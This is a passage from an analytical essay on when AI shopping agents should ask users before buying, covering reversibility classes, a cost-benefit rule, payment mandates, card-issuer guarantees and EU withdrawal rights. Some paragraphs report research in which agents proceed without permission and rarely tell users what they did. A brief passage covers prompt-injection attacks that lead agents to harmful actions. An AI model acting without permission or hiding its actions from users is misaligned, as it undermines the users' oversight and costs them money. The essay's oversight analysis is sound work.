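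However, the user still has to see the message, since the agent treats silence as approval. Waiting also risks losing a scarce item. A two-hour delay would outlast a one-hour sale, and Kumar would still have lost his table. Ordering immediately seems better for a cancellable bargain, but for a non-refundable purchase, a delay is clearly safer than notifying the user afterwards.

Spending caps limit the damage when nobody notices a mistake. Zinc sells an ordering interface to developers, and its *Amazon Price Tracker* explains that an order doesn't go through if the price at checkout exceeds the developer's maximum. A $20 cap on the total would have stopped Operator's $31.43 egg purchase. It wouldn't have stopped Operator from buying $15 eggs that Fowler hadn't asked for, and a $100 cap would let through the $80 shoes in the wrong size. A cap on each order doesn't limit the number of orders,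 so an agent that repeats mistakes also needs a weekly or monthly limit.

Ergomania suggests letting users restrict the agent to certain shops and categories. It also proposes holding the payment in escrow, where neither side can spend it, until the user accepts the delivery or it passes an automated check. If the system releases the money only after the user approves, the user can miss a notice without the seller getting paid. But sellers would have to ship before being paid, and many would presumably refuse or charge more.

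Even in Ergomania's design, the agent sometimes asks first. The design would require approval for any subscription plan change, which would have prevented the €150 charge, and would stop the agent when a purchase crosses a risk threshold the user has set. Its sample message asks the user to approve spending €140 at a shop. A threshold based on price alone would stop the agent before TinyFish's refundable $4,000 hotel booking but let it buy a nonrefundable $40 ticket.

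## The case for asking only when a purchase is hard to undo

An agent can also decide case by case whether to ask before buying. It orders returnable shoes and tells the user afterwards, but asks before paying for a nonrefundable flight. People who favor this argue that the agent should ask when a purchase is hard to undo, not whenever it spends money. If the shoes are wrong, the user has to send them back, but a mistake with the flight will probably cost them the whole fare.

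Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, give the example of a shopping agent that can safely add an item to the cart, because removing it is easy, but may need a person's approval before placing an order that would take an expensive return to reverse. *When Agents Act Unwatched* applies the same principle to agents in general, calling for more evidence and independent review before actions that are harder to repair.

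### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi define five classes, including restorable and compensable, each with a default policy. The shopping examples in this table don't come from their paper.

| Class | What recovery takes | Default policy | Shopping example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing, because nothing outside has changed | Act without asking | Reading a product page |
| Restorable | Putting back a saved earlier state, before any outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify | Editing a shopping list on the user's own computer |
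| Compensable | A known further step at a bounded cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Ordering shoes with free returns |
| Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | An order that only a card dispute could reverse |
| Irreversible | Nothing can recall the action or make up for it | Never act alone | A ticket that nobody will refund or exchange |

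Shoes with free returns are in the compensable class, so the agent should either ask before ordering them or draw on a budget that the user approved in advance. Without a budget, the agent would have to ask about the shoes, just as it would under a policy of confirming every purchase. With a budget of $200 a month for returnable goods, it could buy two $80 pairs without asking but would have to ask before buying a third that month.

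Counting the full price of each order against the budget is safer than counting only the likely cost of undoing it, since some refunds fail. If undoing an order took perhaps $10 in time and postage and only that counted, a $200 budget would cover 20 pairs of shoes, and the user could have $1,600 tied up in orders they had never seen.

A payment standard called the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) has included a similar option. The user gives the agent a mandate, a signed record of what it may buy. One sample mandate is for "some cool red shoes in my size". It doesn't require the user to confirm the cart, but it does require the purchase to be refundable. The agent could then choose any pair from any shop that gives refunds without asking again. The sample has no price limit, so the agent could buy a refundable pair for $900. In later AP2 documentation, an "open" Checkout Mandate plays a similar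 role, recording the user's constraints before the agent settles on a particular cart.

Even the shoe purchase may not count as compensable. Waghmare and Sufi treat deliberately sending content to outsiders as irreversible, and they classify each action by its most severe effect. An order sends the shop the user's name and address, so on a strict reading every online purchase is irreversible and an agent should never make one alone. Waghmare and Sufi probably don't intend this, because they classify a change that triggers incidental notifications by whether someone can reverse the change itself. But they acknowledge that the boundary between disclosure and notification needs clearer guidance.

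### How the classes did in tests

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents can call, such as functions for editing files or creating payments. They classed 333 as having no effect. Of the other 203, they labelled 115 irreversible and only 18 compensable.

The compensable class matters most for shopping, and its labels were among the least stable. Sufi's AI-assisted review matched only 75 of 148 draft labels. It covered all 18 tools labeled compensable in the draft, keeping five in the class, moving 11 to a more severe one and leaving two unrated for lack of evidence. Under the default policies, the agent could no longer use a budget for any of the 11 tools that moved. The review is weak evidence, but two developers applying these definitions in good faith could easily disagree about whether an agent has to ask before placing a returnable order.

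An agent can't tell from a tool's existing labels whether a purchase can be undone. Many tools come with standard hints about whether they only read data, can destroy it or deal with the outside world, but none of these hints can show that an action is compensable, as a refundable order is. When Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints into their own classes, 11 of the 13 compensable tools they could compare came out as irreversible. An agent that relied on the hints would probably treat many refundable orders as final.

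The paper also replays 1,209 recorded runs without attacks and counts how often different policies would have asked for approval. Its own guard, which also tracks what data the agent has read, would have asked 1,904 times. A simple rule that asks before every change and never before reading would have asked 1,895 times. Each policy would have asked 776 times in the 456 retail runs and 332 times in the 200 airline runs.

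Sorting actions into five classes therefore saved users no questions. But the test had no pre-approved budget, so the software asked about every compensable action. A budget would have let an agent order returnable shoes without asking. The recordings also came from a single model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the retail and airline runs were from a benchmark of conversational agents, not shopping agents. The test is weak evidence about how many questions a shopper with a budget would face.

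Asking only about high-severity actions reduced the number of questions to 1,087. But this rule performed worse in a separate set of runs with prompt injection, where 29 harmful actions could be linked to an attack. It would have triggered questions about nine of them, compared with 18 for the simple rule and all 29 for the paper's guard. These attacks targeted messaging, office and banking software, so the proportions may not apply to shops. But the trade-off probably does, because an agent that asks less often gives the user fewer chances to notice a purchase that an attacker wanted.

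### Whether a payment can be undone

A policy based on reversibility also depends on whether a payment counts as reversible, and researchers disagree about this. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents' actions into 12 classes. It classifies moving funds, including executing and settling payments, as irreversible, and a trade within its cancellation window as partially reversible. The paper is a working draft for banks and their regulators, and a bank often can't recover a wire it sent to the wrong account.

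*Task-State Governance* reaches the same conclusion about payments for a different reason. It describes TaskVM, a prototype that lets users roll back an agent's work across several applications. When a payment is final, TaskVM marks it as irreversible and locks it, so that the user doesn't expect the software to undo it. This makes sense for a rollback feature because TaskVM can't take money back from a shop, but the user may still be able to return the goods.

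*Revisable by Design* classifies actions by whether someone can compensate for them at a tolerable cost. It counts a booked ticket as compensable if the user can cancel it for a fee, but lists a settled financial transaction as irreversible. Most people pay for a ticket when they book it, so the same purchase could belong to either class, depending on whether one looks at the booking or the payment.

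How often the agent asks depends largely on whether developers classify the payment alone or the outcome for the buyer. If they classify the payment alone, the agent has to ask before buying the shoes, and the policy becomes much the same as confirming every purchase. If they classify the outcome, the return policy counts and the agent may be able to buy the shoes without asking.

Classifying the payment would also make the answer depend on details that shoppers rarely see. Nike takes payment only when an order ships, so an order there could begin as partially reversible and become irreversible a day later. At a shop that uses Stripe's default, the order would be irreversible at once. The agent would face different rules for the same shoes at the same price, even if both shops offered identical returns.

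### Putting a cost on undoing

Classes also hide how much it costs to undo a purchase. In their shopping example, Canonaco and colleagues assign a cost of 10 units to returning a shipped item and 1 to every other action, including cancelling an order that hasn't shipped.

Suppose the agent has placed an order and needs to undo it so that the item is back in its cart. Before the order ships, the agent has to cancel it, search for the item and add it to the cart again, at a total cost of 3 units. After shipping, it has to return the item first, and the total is 12. These totals assume that everything goes well. The item might become unavailable while the agent is adding it to the cart, in which case the agent has to search again. This could happen any number of times, so the worst-case cost has no limit.

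The paper suggests that an agent may need human approval when the worst-case cost has no acceptable limit. By that standard, the agent in the paper's example would always need approval to place an order, even if cancelling cost almost nothing. But whether the worst case matters depends on what the user wants to get back. A user who only wants a refund can stop after the cancellation or return, at a cost of 1 or 10 units. A user whose agent bought the wrong size of a nearly sold-out shoe also needs the right size, so the worst case matters to them.

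Canonaco and colleagues leave out probabilities because their kind of planning model doesn't include them, but most shoppers would care about the odds. In the worst case, the buyer loses the whole price, whether the seller refuses one return in a thousand or half of all returns. A rule for shopping should treat these sellers differently.

### A rule for when to ask

Such a rule can compare what a question is likely to save with what it costs. It needs five quantities:

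- p, the chance that the agent's order is wrong
- d, the chance that the user catches the mistake when asked
- r, the chance that recourse succeeds after a wrong order
- L, the user's loss if recourse fails
- u, the cost of undoing the order if recourse succeeds

If a wrong order goes through, the user loses L with probability 1 − r and pays u with probability r. On average, the mistake costs (1 − r) × L + r × u. A question at checkout prevents this only if there is a mistake and the user catches it, which happens with probability p × d. The agent should therefore ask when

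p × d × [(1 − r) × L + r × u] > the cost of asking.

The next table applies the rule with invented figures. It assumes that the agent gets 5% of orders wrong and that users catch 90% of mistakes when asked, so p × d is 0.045.

| | Returnable shoes | Nonrefundable fare |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if recourse fails (L) | $80 | $400 |
| Chance that recourse succeeds (r) | 95% | 10% |
| Cost of undoing the order (u) | $10 | $10 |
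| Average cost of a mistake | $13.50 | $361 |
| Value of asking | about $0.61 | about $16 |

If a question costs the user $1 in time and annoyance, the agent should buy the shoes without asking and stop before the fare.

The result for the shoes changes easily with the assumed costs. If answering takes 15 seconds and the user values their time at $30 an hour, the question costs about 13 cents, and the agent should ask about the shoes too. At that rate, asking is worthwhile unless it takes more than about 73 seconds of the user's time. The $10 cost of undoing the order may also be too low. If a return takes an hour, as in the earlier estimate for confirming every purchase, undoing the order costs $30 and the value of asking rises to $1.46. The rule supports buying the shoes without asking only if returns are fairly quick or a question costs the user more than the time spent answering it.

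Whether an agent should ask also depends on how often it makes mistakes. If a question costs $1, asking about the shoes is worthwhile when the agent gets more than about 8% of such orders wrong. OpenAI's Operator made errors in 13% of tasks in its January 2025 test, so an agent with that error rate should have asked. For the fare, the threshold is only about 0.3%, so as agents improve, they could stop asking about returnable goods long before they stop asking about flights.

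The cost of undoing an order should also include harm that remains after a refund. If the user would pay $50 to avoid having no shoes for Saturday's race, the cost of undoing the order rises from $10 to $60. Asking is then worth about $2.75, so the agent should ask, even though the shoes and the shop are the same.

Waiting for an answer can add to the cost of asking. If a bargain would save the user $100, and there is a 10% chance that someone else takes it while the user is deciding, the delay costs $10 on average. At that cost, the agent should ask about a $400 fare if the chance of recourse is below about 45%, and otherwise book immediately.

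### How much depends on recourse

The chance of recourse has a large effect on the result, especially for expensive purchases. The next table keeps the other figures the same.

| Chance that recourse succeeds | Value of asking about the $80 shoes | Value of asking about the $400 fare |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.45 | $0.45 |
| 95% | $0.61 | $1.33 |
| 80% | $1.08 | $3.96 |
| 50% | $2.03 | $9.23 |
| 10% | $3.29 | $16.25 |

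If asking has a cost equivalent to $1, the agent can buy the shoes without asking when recourse is at least 83% likely to succeed. That threshold rises with the price, to about 97% for a $400 purchase.

This complicates TinyFish's example of the $4,000 hotel booking. If undoing the booking works 99% of the time and costs $10, asking is worth about $2.25, so the agent should ask even though the user can cancel for free.

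The chance of recourse also includes the chance that the user notices the mistake in time, so it can be lower than the seller's refund rate. Suppose the only recourse is a 30-minute cancellation window, and 30% of users see the notice before it closes. Even if the seller accepts every cancellation, recourse succeeds only 30% of the time, and asking about the shoes is worth more than $2.60. The rule therefore works well only if the agent can estimate this chance accurately at checkout.

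### Saving the user's attention

The main reason not to ask about purchases that are easy to undo may be that users then give more attention to the remaining questions. The rule above leaves out this effect because it treats each question separately.

Suppose an agent makes nine purchases like the shoes and one like the fare, and each question costs 13 cents. If users always catch 90% of mistakes, asking about all ten is worth about $20 after the cost of the questions, compared with about $16 for asking only about the fare. But if the nine extra questions lower that rate to 60%, asking about all ten is worth only about $13. Asking only about the fare is better if the extra questions would lower the rate below about 72%.

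So whether an agent should ask before purchases that are easy to undo depends on how quickly users stop reading the confirmations, which developers could measure. Hsu and colleagues suggest occasionally showing reviewers an incorrect but harmless action and recording whether they catch it. The software intercepts the action, so nothing happens if they approve it. For example, a shopping agent could ask the user to confirm the wrong size and block the order whatever the user answered. Hsu and colleagues also propose that if people approve everything by reflex, a bank should stop classifying the agent as supervised step by step by a person.

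Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, simulated a more elaborate version of the rule. It multiplies the chance that an action fails by the harm the failure would do, then chooses the least burdensome suitable check, such as a software test or a person's approval. The available checks depend on how reversible the action is. The rule sent 8.7% of actions to a person, compared with 12.6% for a simpler gate that ranked actions by the same calculation. About 7.0% of tasks had at least one seriously harmful failure under the rule, compared with 5.8% under the simpler gate.

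The simulation suggests that a careful rule can avoid about 30% of approvals with little extra harm. But Zhang and colleagues assumed that a person's approval prevents 96% of failures no matter how many approvals the person has to give. This leaves out the inattention that would make asking fewer questions valuable. The simulation also included only read-only, reversible and irreversible actions, and no compensable ones such as a refundable order.

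### Who decides that a purchase is easy to undo

An agent that judges for itself whether to ask may decide too readily that it doesn't need to. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that training and benchmarks reward agents for finishing tasks, so agents tend to go ahead without the information or permission they need. Such an agent could decide that an ambiguous refund policy allows a return because that lets it complete the purchase.

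Some evidence suggests that agents act more readily when an action is reversible. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) repeated several tests on 13 agents using an action that could be undone. In one test, four agents went ahead 21 to 44 percentage points more often than in the original version. That could be reasonable if they then told the user, but most rarely did. In another test, 12 agents acted, and 11 of them told the user in at most half of the runs in which they acted. These tests didn't involve purchases, but acting more often without telling the user would be a problem in shopping, because users can't cancel an order they don't know about.

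Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose that the agent pause before any binding commitment the user hasn't explicitly approved, and that a fixed policy, rather than the model, determine which actions have a high impact. In a preliminary evaluation on 144 scenarios, software that enforced such pauses blocked 87.5–91% of hazardous actions. It scored 75–92% for usability on tasks the user had authorized, so it probably interfered with some legitimate work.

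A placed order is a binding commitment even if the buyer can return the goods, so their approach would probably require approval for the shoes as well. But developers could adopt the fixed policy without requiring approval for every purchase. Ordinary software could keep a list of shops and products with reliable returns, and the agent would ask about anything not on it. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier similarly treats any action it doesn't recognize as irreversible. The list would need regular updates because sellers change their terms.

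Under the decision rule, the agent should also lean toward asking when it is unsure whether a purchase can be undone. Suppose a $100 ticket has a 95% chance of successful recourse if it is refundable and a 10% chance if it isn't, with the other figures unchanged. Asking a question that costs $1 then loses the user about 35 cents on average if the ticket is refundable, but saves about $3.10 if it isn't. The agent should therefore ask unless it is at least about 90% sure that the ticket is refundable.

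When the agent does ask, it can also show the user how it would undo the purchase. *POLAR* (2026) proposes that agents in general work out a sequence of recovery steps and show it to the user before they approve an action. For the shoes, the confirmation could give Nike's 30-minute and 60-day deadlines. The agent might have no way of knowing that the user will be away for the next two months, but the user could see from the deadlines that the return policy wouldn't help them.

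## The case for guaranteeing refunds of agents' mistakes

An agent that asks only when a purchase is hard to undo depends on the shop's refund terms. A fourth view is that companies should guarantee refunds by contract where those terms fall short. The user records what the agent may buy, and the agent buys within those limits. If it makes a mistake, the user gets the money back and someone else bears the loss.

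When an agent buys the wrong thing, the seller has usually done nothing wrong, so the buyer has little recourse. If the item is nonrefundable, an American buyer may have none. Luke Gebb, head of innovation at American Express, told the trade publication Digital Commerce 360 that nobody had worked out what to do when the agent is at fault but the seller and the cardholder are not. He gave the example of a customer who asks for green shoes and whose agent buys a nonrefundable red pair. Under American Express's plan, the customer would not pay for them.

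### American Express's promise

American Express announced Agent Purchase Protection on 14 April 2026. According to its press release, the company will "in the future" protect "eligible customers" from charges related to an agent's error. The customer must have authorized the agent to buy, and the agent must have sent American Express the customer's "authenticated purchase intent", a record of what the customer wants that the customer has approved after proving their identity.

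American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, a page on the company's website, lists the terms of its protection against agents' mistakes. The protection covers US credit cards that American Express issues itself. The agent must be registered with the company and connected to its developer kit. A mistake is eligible if the purchase differs from what the customer approved, but the customer must first start a return with the shop if the shop allows one.

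For an eligible mistake, the company would cover the full price and "other reasonable charges directly incurred". Those charges presumably include return postage, so a user whose agent had checked out as a guest at Nike wouldn't lose money on the return. But the guarantee probably wouldn't compensate the user for having no shoes for Saturday's race.

American Express excludes fraudulent claims. It may also reject claims where the customer's intent was "subjective or non-verifiable", and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. The page doesn't define an eligible customer, and the company can change the terms at any time. Cardholders keep their ordinary right to dispute a charge.

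American Express's protection doesn't seem to be in force yet. When the company announced it, the service for registering agents was still in development. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the full terms were still to come, and Intent Intelligence, the service for recording what customers want, had no live integrations. Without a way to send that record, it's hard to see how any purchase could qualify. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, published in November, calls American Express the only credit card provider "offering protection" against wrong purchases by AI, but the protection had probably only been announced.

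### Checking the purchase before paying

American Express published the specification for Intent Intelligence on 13 October. The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework* describes its four stages. First, the software captures the customer's instructions and limits, and the customer approves them. Second, the system creates an identifier and a token that represents the main limits. Third, the agent exchanges the token for a payment credential, which has the same limits and is used in place of the card number. Fourth, companies handling the purchase can compare it with what the customer approved.

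Customers can set limits for the agent, including a maximum price, an expiry date and preferred shops, according to etailment's *American Express* (2026). They can also make one purchase depend on another, for example by having the agent buy travel insurance only after it has booked the flights.

A system like this could stop some mistakes before anyone needs a refund. In an example from Hannah Bozian, an American Express vice president, a user asks for white Nike shoes in size 9, but the agent sends the order to Adidas. The system would block that purchase, according to Infobae's *Crean un sistema para frenar compras no autorizadas por humanos* (2026). The guarantee matters more for mistakes that are harder to block, such as ordering the wrong size from the right shop. Gebb said shops could choose whether to share the contents of the cart, and without them American Express might see little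 more than the shop's name and the total.

The guarantee would also make a question at checkout less valuable to the user. In the earlier example of the $400 nonrefundable fare, asking was worth about $16. If a guarantor paid 90% of the losses that remained after ordinary recourse, asking would be worth about $2. That is still more than the $1 cost of asking, so the agent should still ask unless the guarantor paid at least about 94% of those losses.

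American Express itself seems to expect agents to check with customers often. EMARKETER's *American Express unveils agentic commerce developer tools and purchase protection* describes a demonstration video in which push notifications prompt the customer to confirm a purchase that the AI has found. Chief executive Stephen Squeri said most users would still give a final sign-off, according to The Daily Upside's *Why American Express Doesn’t Fear an Agentic AI Shop-ocalypse*. Bozian did foresee agents restocking toilet paper and napkins without asking each time, but a guarantee adds little for such cheap, familiar orders.

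### Other companies

The other large payment companies haven't promised to refund agents' mistakes. When an analyst asked Visa chief executive Ryan McInerney about the American Express plan, he said Visa would adapt its rules as agent shopping matured, Payments Dive reported. A Mastercard spokesperson told the same publication that consumers should expect the same fraud protection and dispute resolution whether a person or an agent pays, and Mastercard tells developers that standard chargeback rights apply. Mastercard's position keeps existing protections but doesn't add one for an agent's mistake when the seller did everything right.

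PayPal's Seller Protection applies to agents' purchases, but it protects sellers. PayPal looks at whether the payment was authorized and whether the item arrived, and says it doesn't assess an AI's intent or behavior. If an agent ordered size 9 shoes by mistake and they were delivered correctly, the buyer would have no obvious claim.

No agent developer appears to have made a promise like American Express's either. Andrew Lee, founder of the agent company Tasklet, told CBS News that his company doesn't recommend using agents for shopping yet. The card issuer JPMorgan Chase goes further and blocks agents from shopping with card numbers that its customers give them, while agents already use cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards*.

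### What a mandate can prove

A guarantor needs evidence of what the user authorized. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), the standard behind the "cool red shoes" mandate, aims to provide it. Its original version had two main kinds of mandate. A user present at checkout signed a cart mandate for a particular cart. A user who wanted the agent to shop alone signed an intent mandate beforehand, with conditions such as a budget, product categories or timing. PayPal explains that a third, smaller record, the payment mandate, showed the card issuer that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

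AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* reorganizes these into a Checkout Mandate for what the agent is buying and a linked Payment Mandate for the payment. Eco, a company that publishes guides to the standard, describes the steps when the user is present:

1. The agent fills in both mandates with the details of the order.
2. A separate screen, which the AI doesn't run, shows them to the user and collects a signature.
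3. The user's wallet provider checks the signed payment mandate and gives the agent a payment credential.
4. The shop checks that the order matches the one it created, then starts the payment.
5. The shop and its payment processor issue receipts.

The second step is a confirmation gate, so a user who follows this route is as protected as one whose agent confirms every purchase. Ordinary software displays the order, which also avoids the problem Fowler might have had if Operator had asked him to approve its incorrect total for the eggs. When the user isn't present, the agent relies on an "open" mandate that the user signed earlier. According to Eco, this mandate can include a budget, a list of approved payees, a range of dates and a maximum number of repeat purchases.

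In a dispute, the result depends on what the user signed.

| What the user signed | What happened | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Running shoes, size 10, under $100 | The agent ordered size 9 for $80 | The agent broke a recorded limit |
| Running shoes under $100 | The agent ordered size 9 for $80 | The agent kept to the limits, even though the user wanted size 10 |
| A cart with size 9 shoes for $80 | The agent ordered that cart | The user approved the wrong size |
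| A cart with size 10 shoes for $80 | The shop sent size 9 | The shop made the mistake |

According to Agentic Payment Research's *Protocol Deep Dive*, a secondary summary, the earlier AP2 specification made a similar distinction between wrong items the user had approved and those they hadn't. It left the decision to an adjudicator such as a card network, wallet operator or government agency.

### Records don't refund anyone

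In August, Luitel (2026) criticized this approach in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*. He imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The shop has a record of an order from the user's account, the agent's developer has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the instruction.

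Luitel acknowledges that AP2 could supply part of that connection, but he points out that the protocol doesn't specify who bears the loss, how long companies must keep the evidence, or how anyone can retrieve it later. A user who can prove that the agent disobeyed could therefore still lose $30.

The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would leave much of this gap. Luitel says the bill would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records, but wouldn't expressly require evidence that links the different companies' systems. Another critic, whom Massar's *Agentic Protocol Fragility* identifies as Noyes, called protocols like AP2 "dangerously low on commercial terms", and Massar agrees that there is a gap.

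AP2 was arguably never meant to allocate losses. AP2's *Core concepts* says the protocol supplies evidence that helps payment networks set principles for accountability. That role seems reasonable, since American Express couldn't judge whether an agent made a mistake without some record of the user's instructions. But evidence alone doesn't guarantee a refund, because someone must also have agreed to pay it.

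The criticism that a record can't stop a bad purchase is weaker. If the shop or wallet provider checks a signed limit before taking payment, it can refuse an order that breaks the limit. Luitel himself proposes checking the user's rules at checkout. But an agent may have another way to pay. He notes that it may still be able to use a shop account that the user gave it access to weeks earlier. Operator bought Fowler's eggs through an account with a saved card, so a mandate would have stopped the purchase only if Instacart had refused to sell without one.

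### Target's terms

Target, the American retailer, took a different position in its *Terms & Conditions* of 22 March 2026, which say that purchases by an agent the customer has authorized "are considered transactions authorized by you". They also say Target doesn't guarantee that the agent will act exactly as the customer intends. Thubron concludes in *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors* that customers will have to pay even if the agent orders the wrong items.

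The terms are somewhat narrower than that. They cover only agents that both the customer and Target have approved. One passage limits the customer's responsibility to actions "within the scope of your approved permissions", although the sentence about purchases doesn't repeat the limit. Target says it will evaluate disputes using the permissions in effect at the time, the evidence of authorization and the applicable law. A shop's terms don't determine what counts as authorization under US card law.

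These permissions mostly cover what the agent can do in the account, such as signing in, changing the cart or placing orders. If a user lets an agent place orders and it picks size 9 instead of size 10, it has probably stayed within its permissions. The user has a better argument if the agent exceeds a spending limit they approved.

A Target spokesperson told Business Insider that purchases made through Google's Gemini assistant remain eligible for returns and exchanges under the standard policy, Thubron reports. Target's terms also let customers have an agent start returns. For most of what Target sells, its position therefore causes the customer some trouble but not the loss of the purchase price. The customer also has to review the agent's orders and promptly report anything outside its permissions, so a user who doesn't read the notices is at a disadvantage.

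Target and American Express don't necessarily contradict each other, because Target can treat the order as valid and keep the money while American Express refunds the customer from its own funds. *American Express's ACE Developer Kit* (Musat, 2026) reports that the company also intends to protect sellers from chargebacks caused by agents' errors, and that it treats purchases by a compromised agent as fraud.

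### "A quiet room under $250"

An agent asked to book "a quiet room under $250" has plainly broken the instruction if it books one for $280. If it books a $240 room above a bar, the user will probably think that's a mistake too, but American Express could reject the claim because "quiet" seems about as subjective as "really nice". Laurence Booth, chief executive of Trust Payments, told ABC Money that intent becomes much more subjective when a shopper asks for "the best" option or "good value".

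American Express would review the claim itself, so the company deciding whether there was an error would also pay for it. It has a commercial reason to treat its customers well, but it saves money whenever it denies a claim because it finds the instruction too vague. The customer could still file an ordinary dispute over the charge, but that might fail if the hotel supplied the room it advertised.

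The agent could turn "quiet" into checkable conditions, such as a room on the fifth floor or higher that doesn't face the street, and have the user approve them before it searches. That would make claims easier to decide, but a room that meets these conditions could still be noisy because it is next to the elevator. Users who click through a confirmation at checkout may also click through a list of conditions without reading it. Luitel suggests keeping the user's original words alongside the structured version, so that an investigator can tell whether the agent translated them badly.

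Many useful shopping requests are vague in this way. Gebb described a user who asks for supplies for a three-year-old's unicorn party and gets a cart of ten items. It is easy to check whether the cart is within budget, but hardly anyone could prove that the plates were wrong. A guarantee with these exclusions works best for precise instructions, which agents are presumably least likely to get wrong.

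It can also miss an expensive mistake if the user forgets to set a limit. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* reports that Sebastian Heyneman, a startup founder, told a Tasklet agent to get him a speaking opportunity at Davos, and it secured one for $30,000, which he couldn't afford. Lee said such problems can arise from conflicting instructions. If the recorded request had no maximum price, a $30,000 fee wouldn't deviate from it. Requiring a maximum price in every mandate would be a simple improvement.

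### Carelessness and false claims

A guarantee moves the loss to someone else without making it smaller, and users who are sure of a refund may read their orders less carefully. American Express's terms reduce this risk somewhat, because the customer still has to approve the instructions, notice the mistake and start a return. The terms also exclude vague requests, which gives users a reason to say exactly what they want.

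Developers could become careless too. If American Express pays for an agent's mistakes, the agent's developer, which is best able to prevent them, loses nothing directly. American Express could remove unreliable agents from its register or make their developers repay it, but its published terms mention neither.

The cost to the guarantor depends heavily on what agents buy. If an agent gets 5% of orders wrong and the shop refuses 5% of returns, refunding the price of $80 shoes costs an average of 20 cents per order. For the $400 fare, with a 10% chance of getting the money back without the guarantee, the average is $18 per order, which is probably more than American Express earns from the sale. With a tenth as many mistakes, it is still $1.80. The guarantor may therefore want the agent to ask before buying nonrefundable tickets. Kubinec (2026) raised the issue of cost in *American Express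 releases tools to build AI payments*, and Gebb replied that agents would improve and that confident customers would bring the company more transactions.

Signed records make some false claims easy to reject. A customer who regrets buying size 10 shoes can't blame the agent if the mandate says size 10. But a dishonest customer could sign a mandate for green shoes and then tell the agent in the chat to buy a nonrefundable red pair. The signed record would make this look like the agent's error, and the customer might keep both the shoes and the money. The chat history would expose the trick, which is another reason to preserve it.

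Software could also make false claims more common. PayPal warns sellers that some AI systems may file chargebacks automatically, including false claims that an item never arrived. It adds that even a small error rate adds up at scale. American Express told TechCrunch, according to Infobae, that it hadn't seen a rise in disputes linked to agents' purchases. This is weak evidence of how a guarantee would affect disputes, because few people were using agents to shop and none could yet expect American Express to pay for the agent's mistakes.

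## What the EU 14-day right of withdrawal gives

The EU right of withdrawal is already law, and buyers don't have to give a reason to use it. They therefore don't need a record showing that the agent departed from what they approved, as customers would to claim under American Express's planned guarantee. If the agent chose a coat that isn't "really nice", the buyer can return it as easily as one in the wrong size.

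The rules are in the European Union's *Directive 2011/83/EU* (2011), usually called the Consumer Rights Directive. Each member state must write the directive into its own law, but generally can't give consumers more or less protection than it does, so the procedure is much the same across the EU. The right applies to distance contracts, which a business and a consumer make without meeting, as in an online shop. It covers most ordinary goods, but not made-to-order goods or hotel rooms for fixed dates, for example.

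### From delivery to refund

The 14 days begin when the buyer receives the goods, not when the agent orders them. Delivery to someone the buyer has named, such as a neighbor, also starts the period. If the items in one order arrive separately, the period starts when the last one arrives. For regular deliveries, such as a monthly box of printer paper, it starts when the first one arrives. A buyer who notices an unwanted subscription only when the second box arrives has therefore probably missed the deadline.

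The buyer can also withdraw before the goods arrive. This helps when a shop's cancellation window has closed but the order hasn't been delivered, a period when Nike's American customers can do very little.

The seller has to tell the buyer about the right. If it doesn't, the withdrawal period lasts 12 months longer. If it gives the information late but within those 12 months, the buyer has 14 days from receiving it to withdraw.

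To withdraw, the buyer can use a standard form or make any other clear statement, such as an email. A message sent on the last day is in time even if the seller reads it later, but the buyer must be able to prove they sent it. Posting the goods back without a message is risky because the seller may not know what the buyer intends.

The buyer then has 14 days to send the goods back. They pay the return postage unless the seller agreed to pay it or didn't tell them they would have to. The seller has 14 days from the buyer's message to refund the price and the original delivery charge, but can keep the extra cost of a faster delivery that the buyer expressly chose. The seller can also withhold the refund until the goods come back or the buyer shows they have sent them, whichever comes first.

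Buyers may handle the goods as much as they need to find out what they are and how they work. If further handling lowers the goods' value, they owe the seller for the loss. Trying on a coat at home should be fine, but wearing it to work for a week would not be. Withdrawal creates no other liability for the buyer, which seems to rule out restocking fees. Withdrawal also ends linked contracts automatically, so the user doesn't have to separately cancel a repair plan the agent accepted at checkout.

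### A €90 coat by express delivery

Suppose a user asks an agent for a medium coat, and the agent orders a small one for €90. Standard delivery costs €5, but the agent picks express delivery for €12, so the user pays €102. The shop has given all the legally required information, and the user tries the coat on but doesn't wear it outside.

| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 February | The agent places the order |
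| 3 February | The coat arrives |
| 10 February | The user tries it on and emails the shop to withdraw |
| 12 February | The user posts the coat for €6 and sends the shop the receipt |
| 17 February | Last day on which the user could have withdrawn |
| 24 February | Last day for the shop to pay the refund |

The user gets back €95 and loses €13.

| Item | Paid | Refunded | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
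| Coat | €90 | €90 | €0 |
| Delivery at the standard rate | €5 | €5 | €0 |
| Extra charge for express | €7 | €0 | €7 |
| Return postage | €6 | €0 | €6 |
| Total | €108 | €95 | €13 |

The user may also be without the €95 for 23 days. If they wait until 17 February to withdraw, the refund deadline moves to 3 March. If they have no proof of posting, the shop could hold the money until the parcel arrives.

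A seller's mistake can leave the user much better off. If the shop didn't say who pays for returns, the user loses only €7. If it never mentioned the right of withdrawal, the user has until 17 February 2028 to return the coat, and the shop can't deduct anything for a winter's wear.

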